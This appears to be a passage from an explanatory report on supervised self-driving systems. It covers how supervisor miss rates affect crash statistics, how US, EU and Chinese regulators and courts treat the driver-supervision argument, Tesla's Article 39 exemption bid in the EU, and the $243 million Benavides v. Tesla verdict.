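| Software makes one dangerous error every | Supervisor misses | Collision rate under supervision | Collision rate with nobody supervising |
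|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 km | 1 in 850 | One per 8.5 million km | One per 10,000 km |
| 1 million km | 1 in 8.5 | One per 8.5 million km | One per 1 million km |
| 8.5 million km | Every error | One per 8.5 million km | One per 8.5 million km |

The top row combines mediocre software with an excellent supervisor, and the bottom row combines excellent software with a supervisor who contributes nothing. If a developer took the record as proof of good software and removed the driver, the number of collisions would stay the same in the bottom row but would be 850 times as high in the top row. A regulator who took the record as proof that drivers supervise well could be equally wrong.

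A buyer who only wants to know whether the supervised car is safer than driving by hand can ignore the split, as long as the comparison is fair. But if the software improves and drivers relax, or if a company lets them look away for longer, the old crash rate no longer applies, and how much the rate changes depends on which row the car was in.

Tesla's structured tests in six European cities record errors as well as crashes. Its cars passed 98.9 per cent of 6,974 roundabout tests, which leaves about 77 failures, none of which Tesla considers safety-critical. But the drivers were trained employees on known routes. To measure errors in owners' cars, Tesla would have to reconstruct takeovers, as Waymo did for its test fleet in 2019. Tesla already collects video of many owner takeovers to train its software.

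## How regulators, investigators and courts treat the argument

No regulator is known to have published a miss rate for owners' cars. Without that figure, authorities have had to decide how far to trust a supervising driver, and they have accepted the argument on very different terms.

| | United States | European Union | China, from January 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before release | The manufacturer certifies its own cars | An authority approves the system and its updates | Assessors check the system against a mandatory standard |
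| Keeping the driver attentive | No federal standard | Fixed times for warnings, with exemptions possible | Requirements for the car's interface, instructions and driver training |
| After release | NHTSA can investigate and seek a recall | The manufacturer reports to the authority, which can order changes | The car must record data for investigators |

### Defects and foreseeable misuse in the United States

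An American carmaker can sell a supervised driving system without prior approval. It certifies that its cars meet the federal safety standards, none of which covers this kind of software. NHTSA can act afterwards if it finds a defect that poses an unreasonable risk.

NHTSA stated in a 2016 enforcement bulletin that a system may pose an unreasonable risk to safety if it lets drivers give up control but does not adequately allow for foreseeable situations in which a distracted driver has to take it back. On this reading, a car can be defective even if every component works as its maker intended.

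NHTSA did not apply that reasoning in its first major Autopilot case. In May 2016, a man using Autopilot near Williston, Florida, died when his Tesla hit a lorry crossing the highway. NHTSA closed its investigation in January 2017 without finding a defect. It noted that the system required the driver's full attention and that the lorry should have been visible for at least seven seconds. Later that year, NTSB concluded that Autopilot's design had contributed to the crash by letting the driver disengage from driving for long periods.

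By the December 2023 recall, NHTSA had moved close to NTSB's position and no longer treated the driver's duty to watch as a sufficient safety argument. Tesla disagreed with NHTSA's analysis but carried out the recall.

NHTSA has to build its case from past crashes, whereas in Europe the manufacturer has to produce evidence of safety before it can sell the system.

### The Level 2 loophole

Some American states have stricter rules for autonomous vehicles. California requires a permit to test them on public roads, and permit holders have had to train their test drivers and report collisions. But the state's legal definition of an autonomous vehicle excludes systems that need a person to control or monitor them. Koopman calls this the "Level 2 loophole". A company can keep its software outside the rules by putting a human in the driver's seat and calling the system Level 2, even if it hopes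 to remove the human later.

In December 2016, Uber began testing cars in San Francisco without a permit, arguing that they were not autonomous because an employee was monitoring them. California's Department of Motor Vehicles revoked the registrations of 16 cars, and Uber moved its tests to Arizona, where one of its cars killed a pedestrian 15 months later.

The same department accepted Tesla's classification of Full Self-Driving as Level 2. Tesla had told it in 2020 that the city-driving feature would stay at Level 2 even in its final release, while Musk was publicly promising full autonomy. In January 2022, the department told a state senator that it was reconsidering, but Tesla owners still use the system without a test permit. This is perverse for safety, because the rules apply to trained employees but not to untrained customers.

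There are serious arguments against simply extending the rules to Level 2. Owners cannot meet requirements written for professional test drivers, so the change would amount to a ban. A broad definition would also cover ordinary lane centring combined with cruise control, which millions of cars already have. If supervised cars crash less than cars driven by hand, a ban would lead to more deaths. Defenders of the present rules can add that a Level 2 car has a licensed, insured driver who is legally responsible for it, and that NHTSA already collects crash reports and can order recalls.

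A system's capability is a poor guide to how dangerous it is, so a legislature that instead regulated only the most capable systems, such as those that turn at junctions, could miss dangerous ones. BlueCruise does not drive in cities, yet overreliance on it contributed to two fatal motorway crashes.

Most of these objections do not apply to a narrower reform that leaves Level 2 systems on sale but sets a minimum standard for driver monitoring and requires manufacturers to report mileage as well as crashes. This would give regulators better evidence about whether the software is good enough, though it would not settle the question.

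### UN Regulation 171 and the Article 39 exemption

European countries require type approval, meaning an authority must approve a vehicle system before the manufacturer may sell or activate it. For Level 2 systems, the usual basis is UN Regulation 171, which UNECE adopted in March 2024. Earlier sections described its steering limits and warning times. According to Živě.cz's *Autonomní Tesly budou příští rok jezdit i v Evropě*, manufacturers must also report to the approval authority once a year, and the driver remains fully responsible.

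The regulation accepts the argument from supervision only for certain kinds of driving. For example, it allows hands-free driving on motorways but not on city streets or country roads.

Tesla's system goes beyond this, so the company asked for an exemption under Article 39 of the EU's type-approval law, which covers new technologies that existing rules do not fit. The process has several steps:

1. One country's authority grants a provisional approval, valid only on its own territory.
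2. Other member states may recognise that approval on theirs.
3. The European Commission proposes that the approval should apply throughout the EU, and member states vote in the Technical Committee on Motor Vehicles. A proposal passes if at least 15 of the 27 states, with at least 65 per cent of the EU's population, support it.
4. If they reject the proposal, the first country must revoke its approval within six months, and the national recognitions lapse too. If they accept it, the Commission has to seek changes to the regulation that accommodate the technology.

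Article 39 requires the applicant to show, with test results, that the technology provides at least as much safety as the requirements it does not meet. The applicant does not have to show whether a supervised car is safer than the same car driven by hand, which is the comparison that matters to other people on the road.

### The Dutch approval of Tesla's system

RDW granted Tesla provisional approval on 10 April 2026, after 18 months of testing. In its announcement, RDW wrote that strict, continuous monitoring of the driver made the system "safer than other driver assistance systems". After the Dutch parliament discussed the approval in June, RDW published a longer explanation that gave the same reason but claimed only that the system was "at least as safe as" the others. RDW did not explain the change. The new wording is closer to the legal test and easier to defend.

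Strict monitoring is not enough to support even the weaker conclusion. It does little to prevent harm from errors that happen too fast for the driver to correct or that an attentive driver fails to recognise. Tesla's system also drives in cities, where most of the systems RDW compares it with do not operate, so it can make errors in situations those systems never encounter.

RDW checked Tesla's claims itself. It did more than 1,000 test runs and over 3,000 hours of testing on tracks and public roads, including in busy city traffic and extreme weather. Its data experts reviewed Tesla's statistics. It also used data from 1.8 million km of European driving with the system, and compared test vehicles with recent Teslas that did not have it.

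That comparison is weaker if trained employees supervised the test vehicles, as they did in Tesla's published European tests, because they would probably have watched the road better than owners do after months of uneventful driving. The distance is also short for measuring collision rates. European Teslas driven by hand have about one collision every 2.1 million km, so cars with the same rate would have a 42 per cent chance of covering 1.8 million km without one. RDW may have relied on other measures, such as near-crashes or takeovers, but it has not published them.

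RDW says it cannot release commercially sensitive information. TimesLIVE's *Tesla seeks EU nod for self-driving tech* (2026) describes emails between RDW and Tesla showing that the company tried to prevent the release of information it considered confidential. Other European authorities can obtain more through a non-public exchange system, so RDW's work gets some outside scrutiny. But researchers cannot check RDW's conclusion, and commercial secrecy is a weak reason to withhold totals such as how often drivers had to correct the software.

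In its April letter to RDW, the safety council ETSC asked for evidence that the system prevents crashes that compulsory emergency braking and lane keeping do not. It also asked whether RDW had tested the system at night and in other EU countries, and how it had assessed overreliance over days, weeks and months of use. The question about overreliance is central to the supervision argument, because drivers' attention declined over weeks in the field trials. RDW did not address it in its June explanation, but could eventually answer it using the monthly reports it receives from Tesla.

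SicurAUTO's *TAD Tesla (ex FSD)* (2026) summarises further objections that ETSC set out on 1 December. ETSC says a closed committee should not decide on hands-free driving in cities and wants the matter to go through UNECE's more open process. It also argues that Tesla does not need an exemption to offer advanced assistance, because Mercedes-Benz designed its MB.Drive Assist Pro to meet the next version of UN Regulation 171, which applies in the EU from January 2027.

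ETSC also objects to the speed offset, a setting that lets the driver make the car exceed the speed limit. ETSC says UN Regulation 171 forbids offsets that a driver can set in advance. Tesla originally allowed offsets of up to 50 per cent, but on 3 November it reduced the maximum to 10 per cent and made the setting return to zero whenever the car starts. ETSC maintains that any such offset breaks the rule.

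Higher speed leaves a supervising driver less time to intervene. At 30 km/h, a driver who can brake at 8 m/s² has 1.9 seconds to start braking to avoid hitting a pedestrian who steps out 20 m ahead. The driver has 0.8 seconds at 45 km/h, which the old offset allowed in a 30 km/h zone, and 1.6 seconds at 33 km/h, the most the new offset allows there.

The car can also speed by mistake. In July, the Belgian road-safety group Johanna.be tested it in 30 km/h zones in Brussels. The car exceeded the limit on 16 of 29 stretches, at an average of 44 km/h, and often displayed the wrong limit. It also tried to overtake cyclists on streets where that is not allowed. According to Motori Magazine's *UE blocca l’autorizzazione al Full Self‑Driving di Tesla* (2026), the tests did not involve the speed offset. The supervisor had to notice and correct these errors.

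### Germany, France, Sweden and the vote

Motori Magazine reports that Germany had three reservations in September: the speed offset, use in cities, and the driver's full liability. Germany also considered the name Full Self-Driving misleading. Tesla then renamed the system Tesla Assisted Driving and agreed to the 10 per cent cap. Germany's transport ministry said on 6 October that it supported EU approval, although the system still drives in cities and the driver is still liable.

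France at first opposed the system as it stood because of concerns about speed and driver monitoring. In September it began its own tests with two cars, according to Fakti.bg's *EU postpones discussion on Tesla’s Autopilot*. On 4 December its transport minister, Philippe Tabarot, announced that France would vote in favour. The ministry has asked Tesla to monitor the system more closely on French roads and respond promptly to drivers' feedback, according to Claims Journal's *France to Support Authorization of Tesla’s Assisted Driving Technology at EU Level* (2026).

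Sweden's Transport Administration said in a letter described by TechCentral.ie that the EU should not approve the system unless Tesla removed its ability to exceed speed limits. The 10 per cent cap does not meet that condition.

The committee's agenda for 15 December 2026 lists the approval "with possible vote". No vote had taken place by 4 December, and the Commission could still postpone it. Tesla Mag's *« Avec possibilité de vote »* (2026) calculates that the twelve countries already allowing the system have 28.6 per cent of the EU's population. Germany and France would bring the total to 14 countries and 62.4 per cent, so Tesla would still need at least one more country. Adding Ireland would bring the number of countries to 15, but the share of the population would still be too small.

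The twelve can also vote against. Finland's transport agency has said publicly that recognising the Dutch approval does not commit it to voting yes. However, ETSC knows of no Article 39 proposal that the committee has rejected, and says the Commission usually schedules a vote only when it expects a majority.

Countries that accept the same software can require different supervision. The Netherlands lets drivers take their hands off the wheel, while Italy, which recognised the Dutch approval on 19 November, requires drivers to keep their hands on it. If Italian drivers obey the rule, comparing them with Dutch drivers would help show how much hands-free driving slows the correction of errors.

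### China's mandatory standard

China will have its own binding rules for supervised systems from 1 January 2027. The standard, GB 47955-2026, sets requirements for single-lane, multi-lane and navigation-guided systems. Xinhua's *China issues mandatory standard for combined driver assistance systems* (2026) reports that 70 per cent of new passenger cars sold in China in 2026 have a supervised system, and more than 30 per cent have one that can follow a navigation route.

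Assessors will use track tests, road trials and document reviews, according to Gasgoo's *China issues safety requirements for combined ADAS systems in intelligent connected vehicles* (2026). SESEC, a European project that monitors Chinese standards, found that the draft requirements took much of their content from UN Regulation 171 but differed on driver monitoring, on when the system must switch off and on what the car must record.

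The Hong Kong news site Finet reported that a draft from September 2025 included 46 track tests and a 72-hour road test. At an average of 50 km/h, a car would cover 3,600 km in 72 hours. If it made no dangerous errors over that distance, the test would show, with 95 per cent confidence, only that it averages no more than one every 1,200 km. Software that made dangerous errors that often would still rely heavily on its supervisor.

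The standard also covers driver training, which American and European regulators do not require buyers to take. Training may teach people what the system cannot do, but its effect on crashes is uncertain. In Volvo's experiment, trained drivers crashed nearly as often as those who had only read a manual.

Chinese authorities have also begun to consider more than the driver's conduct when a supervised car crashes. In October 2025, a Changan car on an expressway in Jiangxi failed to detect a broken-down lorry and hit it, killing a family of three. The driver's hands had been off the wheel for about 13 seconds. City News Service's *New China Standards on Smart Driving Focus on Safety, Liability* reports that official investigators gave overreliance and distraction as the main causes.

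In August 2026, four Chinese government agencies started a year-long campaign that includes checking whether carmakers have assessed foreseeable misuse and whether their marketing matches what the cars can do. In September, the Supreme People's Court issued guidance for crashes caused by both driver fault and a vehicle defect. Courts may order manufacturers to hand over the car's data, and buyers have remedies against misleading claims about automation. *Chinese Automated Driving Standards* (2026), an unofficial guide, covers both measures.

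### *Benavides v. Tesla*

American courts have had to decide whether the driver's duty to supervise relieves the manufacturer of responsibility. Juries sided with Tesla in two California trials in 2023 over crashes involving Autopilot. In August 2025, a federal jury in Miami found against Tesla in *Benavides v. Tesla*.

On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S with Autopilot engaged in Key Largo, Florida. He dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car went through a junction at about 62 mph and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, which struck a couple standing beside it. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, aged 22, and seriously injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

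McGee testified that he had expected the car to brake for an obstacle. Tesla blamed him for the crash and pointed out that he had been pressing the accelerator, which overrode the car's control of its speed. The jury assigned 67 per cent of the fault to McGee and 33 per cent to Tesla. Autoblog's *Tesla Fails to Overturn $243 Million Verdict in Fatal Autopilot Crash* reports that Tesla was found partly at fault because the way it designed and released Autopilot helped make driver inattention possible.

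| | Amount |
|---|---|
| Tesla's share of compensation, Benavides's estate | $19.5 million |
| Tesla's share of compensation, Angulo | $23.1 million |
| Punitive damages against Tesla | $200 million |
| Total | About $243 million |

Tesla's share implies that the jury valued the couple's total losses at about $129 million. McGee had settled with the plaintiffs separately, and Tesla had reportedly turned down a $60 million settlement offer.

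In February 2026, Judge Beth Bloom refused to overturn the verdict or order a new trial, finding that the evidence "more than supports" the jury's decision (Insurance Journal, 2026). Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Florida, Georgia and Alabama. In November it argued that McGee's recklessness had caused the crash and that the car had no defect (Curley, *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict*, 2026). The plaintiffs reply that Tesla misled McGee about Autopilot's safety (Curley, *Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M Crash Verdict*, 2026). No ruling on the appeal is known.

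The court could also uphold the finding of fault but reduce the damages. The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia want it to limit punitive damages to three times the compensation, according to 凤凰网's *Model S自动驾驶致路人死亡* (2026). That would cut the $200 million award to about $128 million if the limit is calculated from Tesla's share of the compensation, but leave it unchanged if calculated from the full $129 million.

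The jury put most of the blame on McGee but rejected the idea that a driver's negligence relieves the manufacturer of all responsibility. The verdict does not make manufacturers responsible whenever a supervisor looks away, and juries in other cases are free to decide differently.

Tesla tells regulators that drivers' supervision makes its software safe, but in this case it tells the court that a driver's failure to supervise caused the crash. Both claims can be true only if such failures are rare.

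### The moral crumple zone

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for the position of a person who takes the blame for a machine they could barely control. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), she compares such people to the part of a car that collapses in a collision to protect the passengers. Blaming the nearest human operator protects the technology and its makers.

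One of her examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, where operators misjudged the situation partly because of a misleading indicator light for a valve. Another is Air France Flight 447, which crashed in 2009 after its autopilot disconnected and the crew had to fly by hand in conditions they had rarely practised. She argues that public accounts of both accidents focused on human error and gave too little attention to the systems that made it likely.

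The Tempe crash partly fits this pattern. A court sentenced the safety driver, and prosecutors never charged Uber despite its poor oversight, but the driver had been streaming television instead of watching the road.

Defenders of the manufacturers can therefore reply that a driver who agrees to supervise should be held responsible for failing to do so. Almost anyone can watch the road, and an owner who doesn't want to supervise can drive by hand. In Jalopnik's *Tesla Must Pay $243 Million Judgement Over Fatal 2019 Autopilot Crash*, Tesla argues that carmakers do not "insure the world against harm" from reckless drivers. A manufacturers' association makes a similar argument in Kang's *Biz Group Urges 11th Circ. To Toss $243M Tesla Crash Verdict* (2026). Drivers who expected the manufacturer to pay for their mistakes might also watch less carefully, which would undermine the argument that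 human supervision makes the software safe to release.

This reply is a good reason to hold McGee responsible, but not solely responsible. Each driver chooses whether to pick up a phone, but a company with a million customers can predict that some will. The company can make that less likely through better monitoring, honest marketing and limits on where the system works, and no individual driver can do these things. People outside the car, like Benavides and Angulo, never agreed to rely on anyone's supervision.

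Both sides of the appeal also make claims about incentives. Kang's *Tesla's $243M Crash Verdict Can't Stand, Biz Groups Say* (2026) reports that business groups led by the US Chamber of Commerce warn the verdict could stifle innovation. Curley's *Plaintiffs Bar Says $243M Tesla Verdict Doesn't Hurt Innovation* (2026) reports the plaintiffs' lawyers' answer that liability encourages companies to make safer products. A manufacturer would save nothing in damages by improving its driver monitoring if drivers bore the whole cost of missed errors, but it might withdraw systems that prevent more crashes than they cause if manufacturers bore all of it.

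The driver's agreement to supervise the car matters most when the driver had time to act but was looking at a phone. It matters much less when the driver was watching the road and reasonably expected the car to brake, especially if the manufacturer's marketing encouraged that expectation. It does not matter when the error was too fast for anyone to correct.
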